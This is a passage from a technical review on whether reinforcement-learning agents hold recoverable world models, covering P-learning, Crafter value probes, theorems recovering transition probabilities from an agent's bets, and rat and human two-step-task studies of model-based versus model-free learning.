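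The planning results are much harder to explain this way. In a model where nothing changes, no policy can reach any goal. To reach a target velocity, the policy had to account for how each action accelerates the joints, and the extraction procedure could get this information only from the Q-values.

The comparison of 42 network sizes also supports the claim that the values matter. The extraction procedure was the same each time, so the differences in accuracy must come from the agents. The extracted models also improved during training as the agents' returns rose. But the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the procedure itself added equally to every model.

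The two MountainCar models are more ambiguous evidence. Letcher and colleagues take the models' similarity as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the models also share most of their errors. One would expect an agent trained on positions and one trained on velocities to make somewhat different mistakes, so the shared errors may well come from the shared starting point and network design.

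Only the accuracy of the model that P-learning finds is evidence that the agent learned something about the environment. Finding a single definite model is not enough. Letcher and colleagues prove that with as many goals as states, almost any set of numbers in place of the Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, so even an untrained network would typically have one.

For the windy grid world, Letcher and colleagues helped the procedure in a different way, by supplying a list of neighbouring cells. This reduced the possible outcomes of each action from 68 to five. The list doesn't include the probabilities of those outcomes, but it can make the recovered transitions much more accurate. In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) had earlier trained a Q-learner with every cell of a four-room grid as a goal, then solved the Bellman equations for the transitions. Some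 of the recovered transitions were wrong when any cell could be the next state, because the values were not accurate for all states and goals. Allowing only neighbouring cells corrected these errors.

The deterministic version of FourRooms is the cleanest test. Column matching has no initial guess and chose among all 68 cells, yet its error fell to zero as the agent trained. It was helped by the assumption that every move had a single outcome and by random noise in the training reward, but the correct cell could only be identified from the agent's values.

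### What the agent can do with its recoverable model

These agents have a recoverable model, but nothing in the experiments suggests that they use it. To act, an agent looks up the Q-values for its current goal and takes the action with the highest. It never compares Q-values for different goals, the step that identified room A in the maze. The Reacher agent could not aim for a velocity. One program extracted a model from its Q-values, and another planned with that model to produce a new policy that could. This capability belongs to the agent and the two programs together, although Letcher and colleagues call it a hidden capability of the agent.

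Nangue Tasse and colleagues programmed their agent to infer next states from its own values and use them for simulated steps, as in Dyna. Early in training the inferred transitions were wrong and would have harmed learning, so the agent used them only where they satisfied the Bellman equations almost exactly. It then learned from fewer real steps than the same agent without planning. The agent used the recovered model only to improve its values between choices.

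It is less clear whether the agent represents the model. With a goal for each state and a single policy, the Q-values are equivalent to a successor table, so either both should count as representing the model or neither should. In other cases, recovering the transitions also requires reward functions and policies from outside, and in Reacher it required training a second network, which is much more than applying a simple map to the agent's activations.

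The results also leave out many agents. Letcher and colleagues list several limits:

- The theory does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe, or agents that don't learn Q-values.
- For continuous environments with random outcomes, it requires a policy that is the same for every goal.
- Nobody has yet tested P-learning on very large finite environments.

Recovering a model from an agent's value estimates is not meant to replace learning one directly. According to the earlier draft, training a model from scratch is more efficient for anyone who needs only a model and can still interact with the environment. The most common kind of agent, trained on one sparse reward, may not have a unique recoverable model.

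### A value network in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) looked for a world model in an agent with a single reward function. They trained the agent with PPO on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in a run, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and receives small rewards or penalties when its health changes. After 10 billion steps of training, Naderi and colleagues examined the agent's value network, which estimates state values.

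The researchers changed one part of a state, kept the rest fixed, and checked whether the estimated value changed as the rules of the game would suggest. They didn't try to extract a transition function. For example, an agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. So they took states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, and created versions with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value.

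| Test | States | Expected order | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 3,483 | diamond and iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 95.6% |
| Iron | 6,567 | iron and stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 87.7% |
| Plant | 1,883 | ripe plant above unripe plant | 99.3% |

Random values would be right a quarter of the time in the first two tests and half the time in the third, so the value network clearly responds to these features. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it has learned the rules and contains an implicit world model.

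However, a network could pass the diamond test without having learned that the diamond requires the pickaxe. Suppose it adds 1 for a visible diamond and 0.5 for an iron pickaxe, each regardless of whether the other is present. Its values for the four versions would be 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so it would pass every time.

Another of their findings makes this explanation less likely. Possessions usually lower the estimated value, because an agent that already has many items has fewer achievements left to earn. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states, the late inventory gave the lower value in both states for 89% of pairs. If the pickaxe lowers the value when there is no diamond, a network that only adds up features would assign a higher value to a diamond without a pickaxe than to a diamond with one. The network's ranking differs, which suggests that it combines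 the two.

A more direct test would compare how much the diamond adds to the value with and without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for water and food. In 82% of states, visible water added most to the value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health. The result for cows, which the agent can eat, was 83%.

Even a network that combines features correctly may have only accurate values. Suppose exit X in the original maze gives a reward of 10 only if the agent carries a key. A table of correct values would contain 10 for room A with the key and 0 without it. The table would pass a test like the one for diamonds, but it wouldn't record where any action leads. Likewise, the ranking in Crafter would be the same if collecting a diamond moved the agent to another part of the map, as long as the agent's expected future reward stayed the same.

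The choice of states also made the tests easier. In the diamond and plant tests, the agent was facing the object and about to collect it, so the reward was one step away. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the diamond test doesn't show whether the network can judge if a distant diamond is reachable. They removed diamonds by replacing them with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the change wasn't neutral.

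The values for stone show that such rankings can be a poor test of whether an agent has learned the rules. An agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the value network typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone alone. The agent still collected stone in every evaluation run at this stage of training. The lower value may be correct, since collecting stone gives no reward after the first time. If an agent can fail a ranking test while reliably acting on the rule, then passing the test is weak evidence that it has a model of the rule.

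The Crafter results are therefore good evidence that the value network's estimates are accurate and depend on the situation. Such estimates would satisfy Zhu's broad definition of a world model, but not a definition that requires a transition function. P-learning cannot recover a transition function from this agent, because the agent has no Q-values, only one reward function, and a limited view of its surroundings. PPO uses the value estimates only during training. Afterwards the policy network chooses every action, so even a complete model in the value estimates would not affect what the agent does.

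## Recovering the environment's dynamics from an agent's choices

P-learning needs Q-values, which an agent that has learned only a policy doesn't have, but we can still observe the agent's choices. If we offer it two tasks and it attempts the one that is likelier to succeed, we can learn from its choice which task that is. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how to recover the whole transition function by combining many such choices.

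### Assumptions and error bound

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent always sees which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. The two-exit maze qualifies if the exits lead back to the start instead of ending the run.

The agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order or let the agent choose between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a set series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

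Competence means staying within a *failure rate* δ on every goal of depth up to n. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. They prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

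$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent and goals of depth 51, the bound on the error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 if the outcome has a probability of 0.5. The bound can be large relative to the probability of a rare outcome. If the probability is 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, or twice the probability. If an outcome is certain or impossible, the bound is zero.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would reach the same bound of 0.1 with goals of depth 501. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But few agents can keep their failure rate fixed as the goals get longer. An agent with 90% of the best possible chance of achieving a sub-goal once has less than 10% of the best possible chance of achieving it 22 times in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World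 Models in Pieces* that every imperfect deterministic agent that responds only to the current state and the goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

### How a series of bets locates a probability

Suppose the left door in the maze is faulty and leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B otherwise. To find this number from the agent's choices, we give it a goal that works like a bet. The agent has to go through the left door ten times, returning to the start after each attempt. Before it begins, it makes one extra move to announce its bet. Moving left means that at most k of the ten attempts will lead to A, and moving right means that more than k will. After that the agent can't influence the count, so its chance of success depends only on the bet:

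| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

As we raise k, a perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The switch would come at the same place for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so a more precise estimate needs more attempts. Each attempt has two sub-goals, going through the door and getting the outcome, and the announcement adds one more, so goals of depth 51 allow 25 attempts.

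An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may choose the worse bet if that bet is at least 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 7, the worse bet's probability of success is 0.38, which is more than 60% of the better bet's 0.62. The agent might therefore switch at k = 8, and we would estimate 0.8.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the full transition function. It uses only the agent's first move for each goal. The proof requires competence at far fewer goals than the full set of depth n, because about n bets per transition are enough.

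### Agents that care only about the next step

The bets work because they compare different numbers of successes for the same action. Goals about only the next state do not allow this comparison. If the goal is to be in room A at the next step and the agent goes left, we learn only that left is at least as likely as right to lead to A. The two probabilities could be 1 and 0, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.01 and 0.01.

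Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that optimise only for immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent chooses optimally for every possible set of target states, its choices need not put limits on any transition probability. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The agent needs to know how its actions rank for each target, but its choices need not reveal how likely any outcome is.

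### An experiment with agents that fail at some goals

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on others, in which case the first theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. At every goal depth, they failed completely on some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities, with these average errors:

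| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

However, these agents were model-based. The choices given to the procedure came from agents that estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used them to place bets. With 10,000 steps, an agent tried each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agent's own model. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure tolerates some failures, but it did not test whether a model-free agent would give similar results.

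*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this tolerance. Its theorem requires only a low average failure rate over all the bets, and it bounds the average error over all transitions. The bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average failure rate and doesn't shrink with longer goals. If the average failure rate is 0.04, the bound never falls below 0.04.

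Lu and colleagues instead ask which individual transitions an agent's choices reveal accurately. They have the agent choose between betting on exactly r successes and betting on exactly r + 1, which locates a probability more precisely. For a perfect agent and 25 attempts, their error bound is about 0.02. But their method needs a transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify that the agent is competent on that transition. This makes the method more useful for auditing an agent in a known environment than for discovering how an unknown environment works.

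### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide every bet always achieves at least half the best possible chance, but its choices reveal nothing. For m attempts, the error is at most

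$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac{1}{m},\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With P = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures, this is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't fully observe the state and, surprisingly, even when all states look the same. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually go through the left door ten times, whether or not it can tell where it is, so it only has to choose the right bet at the start. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without being able to detect that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for delay. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in an environment where all states look the same could be optimal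 without knowing any transition probabilities.

When tests refer to observations, as Nayebi's do, low regret no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the transition function, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Nayebi instead proves that a low-regret agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions, if the tests depend on the difference. This result seems more relevant to agents with a limited view of their surroundings, since they will rarely have goals whose outcome they can't observe.

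A further result by Cifuentes requires less generality from the agent. The bets above have many alternatives, because "at most 7 of 10" covers every order in which the successes could occur. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as reaching A once or missing it four times in a row. Suppose the door leads to A with probability 0.3. An agent should prefer three misses in a row (probability 0.34) to one success (0.30), but prefer one success to four misses in a row (0.24). These two choices alone imply that the door's probability of leading to A is between 0.276 and 0.318.

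Richens and colleagues used bets of the same form in the simplified procedure in their experiment. Cifuentes proves that for deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the depth grows. The number of goals the agent must be good at also grows much more slowly with depth than in the original theorem.

### Whether a recoverable model is the agent's own

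Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) state that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, suggests that agents rely on these models, which the theorem does not show.

They defend the claim that the agent must have learned the model by pointing out that interpretability researchers also say a network has a world model when they find a map, usually a probe, that recovers one. The agent's activations produce its choices, so any information in the choices must also be in the network. Unlike a probe, the betting procedure needs no training, so it can't learn part of the model itself.

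However, a probe reads the activations from a single input, while the betting procedure has to combine many of the agent's responses. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 attempts, the procedure can use up to 50,000 choices, although a more efficient search would need fewer.

Suppose we train a Q-learner on each bet separately, by trial and error. For k = 6 it learns that the two announcements are worth 0.35 and 0.65, and for k = 7 that they are worth 0.62 and 0.38. It then bets correctly without estimating how often the door leads to A. An observer can get that number only by comparing the Q-learner's choices across bets and finding where they switch. The Q-learner therefore has a recoverable model, but this gives us no reason to think that it represents or uses one.

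An even simpler agent would also pass. It could store the right announcement for each of the 50,000 bets in a lookup table, then move at random. By Cifuentes's argument, it would be optimal on all of these bets. It would not need to predict anything or know how to get from one room to another.

The usual reply is that such tables are impractical. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* accepts that an infinite lookup table could imitate an agent perfectly, but argues that the question in its title has to be about systems with limited memory. The form of the bets supports this reply. For each transition, the correct answer is "more than" up to some k and "at most" from there on, so the shortest way to store the answers is to record the switching point. Dividing that point by the number of attempts gives the transition probability. A network that is too small to memorise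 each answer, or that bets correctly on goals it never trained on, may therefore have learned something close to a transition function. Such a network plausibly represents a model, but only examining it could confirm this.

Richens and colleagues also object to the experiments that would normally provide such confirmation, in which researchers change part of a network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes to match. In their view, expecting the agent to adapt already assumes that it has a causal world model, so the test risks being circular. This objection seems weak, because researchers can run the test without assuming that the agent will adapt. If the agent carries on as before, the test has failed.

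An agent can also have a model that its choices don't reveal. If a program stores the correct transition table but picks its actions at random, no procedure can recover the table from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss what an agent knows if the agent plans badly, and that probing might succeed in such cases.

The procedure can also return a false model. If an agent always bets on "at most k", the estimate is 0 whatever the door does. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour would count as competent. As with P-learning, finding a model that fits the behaviour is not enough to connect it to the real transitions. That also requires assuming that the agent is competent.

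Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this if it means that learning such an agent's policy requires as much information about the environment as learning an approximate model. But the theorem does not rule out learning the policy with a model-free algorithm. The Q-learner that practises each bet learns it this way, although practising every bet separately would take an enormous amount of experience.

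### Agents trained for a single task

Most model-free agents learn to maximise one reward and can't accept new goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They call the goals in the original theorem "unnatural" and use ordinary rewards for being in certain states instead. If every possible transition function is equally likely at the start, learning which deterministic policy is optimal provides exactly N log₂ K bits of information about an environment with N states and K actions.

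The proof relies on a symmetry. If going left in the starting state is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of left and right in that state makes going right optimal. The same swap works for any state and any pair of actions, so each of the K^N possible policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning the optimal policy rules out the environments where a different policy is optimal. This provides the same amount of information for every reward function that assigns different rewards to at least two states.

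In an environment the size of the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. The full transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent stores this information, and a list of actions would be enough. An agent could therefore play a single game perfectly even if nobody could work out from its choices where any one action leads.

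## Evidence from animal and human learning

Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may know that the lever produces food, or it may press only because pressing has been rewarded in the past. Its behaviour looks the same either way until something changes, such as the value of the food. Revaluation tests come from this research, and decades of results show how much researchers can infer from them about what a learner has stored.

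### Devaluing a reward

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then make one flavour less appealing, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, they let the rat press either lever without giving it any pellets.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains what the test measures. A rat that has learned which lever produces which flavour should prefer the lever for the unspoiled flavour, while a rat that has stored only how good each lever was should press both as before. No pellets arrive during the test, so pressing the levers can't teach the rat that one has become worse. With two levers, a general loss of appetite can't explain a preference for one of them.

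Rats pass this test early in training. After long training under suitable conditions, they may keep pressing the lever for the spoiled food. Psychologists call the early behaviour goal-directed and the later behaviour habitual. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has a model-based system that produces goal-directed actions and a model-free system that produces habits, and that the two compete for control.

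Damage to different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, affects the two kinds of behaviour separately, as Russek and colleagues recount. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum don't adjust to devaluation. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum adjust even after long training, when healthy rats would have formed a habit. This is good evidence for two systems, but weaker evidence that one of them plans, because the two regions belong to parallel circuits with a similar structure and both receive dopamine, which most theories connect with model-free learning.

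A rat also needs very little knowledge to pass the test. It only has to know the single step from each lever to the flavour it produces, and how much it now wants each flavour. The successor agent passes the equivalent test in the maze by changing one number in its list of rewards.

Another classic result is harder to explain by purely model-free learning. Edward Tolman and others let rats explore a maze for several days without food. When food appeared at the goal, these rats learned the route faster than rats that had received food from the beginning. A Q-learner would gain nothing from such exploration, because every reward would be zero and its Q-values would stay at zero.

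The rats' advantage depended on how they had explored. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which some rats explored until they reached the future food location, while others explored for the same length of time but could be taken out of the maze anywhere. The first group learned faster once there was food. Menezes and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated agents that learned successor features during 50 unrewarded runs. This is expected because a successor table depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it.

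A planner with a complete map would do equally well no matter how it had explored. But the rats' map may have been incomplete, so the result does not rule out planning.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment gives only one test per change in the food. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the *two-step task*, which gives useful information on almost every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen otherwise, and the other has the opposite probabilities. Each screen then offers two more options, which pay money with different probabilities. These payment probabilities drift slowly, so people have to keep learning, but the 70/30 transitions stay the same.

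Suppose that the left symbol usually leads to green and the right one to yellow. To keep the arithmetic short, we can ignore the second choice and give each colour a single value, starting at 0.5. A person chooses left, unexpectedly reaches yellow, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the win to its first choice. With a step size of 0.5, it raises the value of left from 0.5 to 0.75 and chooses left again. A model-based learner raises the value of yellow to 0.75 instead and calculates

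$$\text{left}=0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.75=0.575$$

$$\text{right}=0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.75=0.675$$

It therefore switches to right, which is the better way to get back to yellow. The same calculation for all four possible results gives these values for left and right:

| Result after choosing left | Model-free values | Next choice | Model-based values | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, win | 0.75 and 0.5 | left | 0.675 and 0.575 | left |
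| green, no win | 0.25 and 0.5 | right | 0.325 and 0.425 | right |
| yellow, win | 0.75 and 0.5 | left | 0.575 and 0.675 | right |
| yellow, no win | 0.25 and 0.5 | right | 0.425 and 0.325 | left |

The model-free learner repeats its first choice after any win. The model-based learner repeats it after a win that followed a common transition, but switches after a win that followed a rare one. Real learners are less consistent, so researchers compare how often people repeat their first choice after each of the four combinations of win or loss and common or rare transition.

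Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on about 200 trials each and found both patterns. People repeated their choice more often after a win, but this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 people, the dependence on the transition in 10, and both in 7. Daw and colleagues then fitted a learner that chooses according to a weighted average of model-free and model-based values. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

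The researchers also scanned the participants' brains. They expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow a model-free learner's prediction errors, regardless of how each person chose. But the activity reflected both model-free and model-based values, and reflected model-based values more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This gave the researchers a reason to doubt that the brain has a separate model-free learner, even though their experiment made the two-system account popular.

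A successor agent's row for left would contain 0.7 expected visits to green and 0.3 to yellow, so the agent would calculate the same values as the model-based learner. The dependence on the transition therefore does not show that people search ahead either.

The weight of 39% is also a poor measure of what people are able to do, because planning barely increases reward in this task. When Akam and colleagues simulated both learners with the best settings for each, the model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the model-based learner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) found almost no relation between model-based weight and reward across a wide range of settings. In a version they designed so that planning did earn more, people relied on it more. Someone who scores low on the original task may therefore have a good model but see no point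 in using it.

Psychiatric researchers still use versions of the task to measure "model-based planning". *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* draws on five samples of people who did it.

### Model-free learners that look model-based

Akam and colleagues wanted a version of the task that would suit animals, which tend to give up on complicated strategies that bring little reward. They raised the probability of the common transition to 80% and removed the second choice. One screen now gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. These changes made planning worthwhile, since a planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59.4%. But the model-free learner now also seemed to take the transitions into account, even though its updates ignored them.

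This happens because good choices are correlated with certain results. Suppose the learner picks the better symbol half the time. It will have picked that symbol in 80% of the trials with a common transition and a win, but in only 20% of those with a rare transition and a win. The learner has usually already given the better symbol a higher value, so it is more likely to choose that symbol again. It therefore repeats its choice more often when a win follows a common transition than when it follows a rare one.

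Researchers can remove this effect by adding a predictor to their statistical analysis for whether each choice was the better one. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also showed that fairly small changes to the task can make a purely model-free agent produce the supposedly model-based pattern.

This correction doesn't help if the model-free learner has a richer description of its state. In the table above, the model-based learner's next choice depends only on the colour it reached and whether it won. It goes left after a win at green or a loss at yellow, and right after the other two results. A Q-learner can learn these four responses by trial and error if its state includes the last trial's result. Its Q-table then has eight entries, one for each combination of last result and next choice, and contains no transition probabilities.

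Akam and colleagues simulated such a learner, and both the usual and the corrected analysis classified it as model-based. They also simulated a learner that estimates which screen currently gives more reward and always responds to a given answer with the same choice. It has a state representation but no transition function. Both learners won more often than the simple model-free one, so an animal that practises for long enough has an incentive to learn these strategies. Akam and colleagues note that people could in principle use them in the original task too.

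In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free algorithm to train a neural network that made model-based choices. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that its activity carried over from one step to the next, and its inputs included its last action and reward. After training it on many runs of a two-step task, they froze its weights. The network still adjusted its choices from trial to trial, and it responded to rare transitions as a model-based learner would. Since the weights could no longer change, the adjustments must have come from the network's activity.

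The network's choices in the two-step task are compatible with two explanations. Model-free training may have produced a model-based learner inside the network, or the network may have learned something like the four responses, since a recurrent network can remember its last result.

The difference between habits and goal-directed actions can also appear without a planner. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) trained two recurrent networks together by reinforcement learning. A control network chose the actions, while a default network learned to predict those choices as simply as possible. A cue indicated which of two goals the agent should walk to, and one goal was cued more often than the other. The complete agent went to the cued goal each time. When the researchers removed the control network, the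 agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent goal, much like people with damage to the front of the brain who keep returning to familiar places. Both networks output only action probabilities, and neither has a component that predicts the next state.

### Model-based learners that look model-free

A purely model-based learner can also be mistaken for a partly model-free one. In a 2019 preprint, Feher da Silva and Hare showed that this can happen when the learner has a wrong model of the task. They also found that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. When they gave participants more detailed instructions than usual, the participants' choices became mainly model-based, with little or no model-free influence.

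A small change to the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose a person knows the 70/30 transitions but believes that rare transitions are glitches, so that whatever happens after one says little about the future. This person uses a step size of 0.5 after common transitions and 0.1 after rare ones:

| Result after choosing left | Value of left | Value of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
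| green, win | 0.675 | 0.575 | 0.10 |
| green, no win | 0.325 | 0.425 | −0.10 |
| yellow, win | 0.515 | 0.535 | −0.02 |
| yellow, no win | 0.485 | 0.465 | 0.02 |

Across the two colours, left has an average advantage of 0.04 after a win and an average disadvantage of 0.04 after a loss. The standard analysis would attribute this general effect of winning to model-free learning, even though the person calculates every value from the transition probabilities.

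Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine suggested another way for planners to look model-free. People may choose a whole sequence in advance, such as "left, then left", and carry it out, ignoring the colour in between. If the sequence earns a reward, they choose it again, whether the transition was common or rare.

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, tested this explanation by replacing wins and losses with payments from −5 to 5. In the original task, a planner can treat all wins as the same final state, which any sequence reaches with some probability. With many different payments, a planner would more naturally treat each second choice as leading to its own final state. After this change, simulated planners that chose whole sequences no longer looked model-free. People still did, and they also showed clear signs of choosing sequences.

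These experiments are good evidence against the idea that action sequences explain everything. They are weaker evidence against participants having a wrong model, because someone who discounts rare transitions could behave the same way whatever the size of the payments.

Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn object to classifying learning as either model-free or model-based. Several processes affect these choices, including memory for recent events and the way a person divides the task into states, and neither label describes them well. Feher da Silva and Hare likewise conclude that people form a wide variety of models and that the simple two-way division is inadequate. This seems right for the two-step task, where researchers summarise all these differences with one number between 0 and 1.

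### Changing rewards and transitions in people

It is more informative to change different parts of a task, as with the exits of the maze. Ida Momennejad and colleagues did this in 2017 to test whether people use anything like a successor representation. In their first experiment, 58 people played twenty short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures and learned which ended in the larger reward. They then watched only the later parts of the sequences. In some games the rewards had swapped, in some the links between the second and third pictures had swapped, and in others nothing had changed. Finally, they said which starting picture they preferred.

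People changed their preference most after a change in rewards, less after a change in transitions, and least when nothing had changed. In the maze, the planner adapted to both kinds of change, while the successor agent adapted only to the new reward. Momennejad and colleagues reproduced the human results by combining the two approaches.

But people may plan and learn new transitions less well than new rewards. A second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle, included a test of this explanation. In one version, the experimenters put a large reward in a place that people had learned to avoid, like the 20 at exit Z in the maze. Only a reward changes, so a planner that is slow to learn transitions should have no trouble. A successor agent should fail, as it did in the maze.

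People also had trouble with this change. The odds that they switched to the better first move were about half as high as after an ordinary change in reward. After a change in transitions, the odds were about 45% as high. In both cases, people still switched far more often than when no switch was necessary.

A larger study, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, October 2026), contradicts part of this. It adapted the task to compare people with different drinking habits. In one sample, 130 low-risk drinkers searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. They adapted well to new rewards, but after a change in transitions they switched no more reliably than when nothing relevant had changed. When the new reward was in a place they had learned to avoid, they did as well as after an ordinary change in reward.

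Neither an ordinary successor agent nor an ordinary planner behaves like this. Musial and colleagues therefore simulated a planner that updates transitions more slowly than rewards, and it reproduced the main pattern. We can see why in the maze. Suppose the exits swap, so that A now leads to Y and B to X, and the planner moves its transition probabilities by only 30% after each observation. After seeing each room's new exit once, it calculates

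$$\text{left}=0.9\times(0.7\times10+0.3\times1)=6.57$$

$$\text{right}=0.9\times(0.3\times10+0.7\times1)=3.33$$

The agent still goes left. After a second look at each room, the values are 4.87 and 5.03, and it goes right. This agent has a transition function and looks ahead every time it chooses, but fails the test because its model is out of date.

A different successor table can also explain the results. It could store what would follow from random choices instead of what follows under the person's usual policy. In the maze with the extra exit Z, such an agent expects 0.45 visits to each of Y and Z after going right. When it finds the reward of 20 at Z, it calculates 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 20 = 9.45 for right and 9 for left, so it goes right. It would still fail to adjust if the exits were swapped.

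Musial and colleagues compared how well the two explanations fitted each person's choices, using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The average score was 141 for a random-policy table that stores only visits to a few goals and 148 for the slow planner, with standard errors of about 6. Adding a model-free component to the table lowered its average to 129. They consider this combination the most likely explanation but acknowledge that the data can't clearly separate it from the slow planner. They thought of the random-policy explanation only after seeing the results.

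The evidence from response times is mixed. In the 2026 study, people took about 529 milliseconds to choose after a change in transitions and 576 after a change in rewards. Musial and colleagues argue that people who had to search through a model would not be faster after a change in transitions. But in the 2017 experiment with pictures, people were slower after a change in transitions, which Momennejad and colleagues took as a possible sign of planning.

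Both studies also gave people time to think between learning about the change and making the final choice. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* uses an experiment with 24 people to argue that the brain links separate experiences by replaying them during such periods. If so, people, like the Q-learner with ample replay, could pass a revaluation test using only stored values.

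### What dopamine signals

If the brain learns values without a model, some signal in it should correspond to the algorithm's errors. For state values, the error in temporal-difference learning is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Suppose an animal expects a reward of 10 at the end of a trial. The error is 0 if the reward arrives and −10 if it doesn't. An unexpected reward of 10 gives an error of +10.

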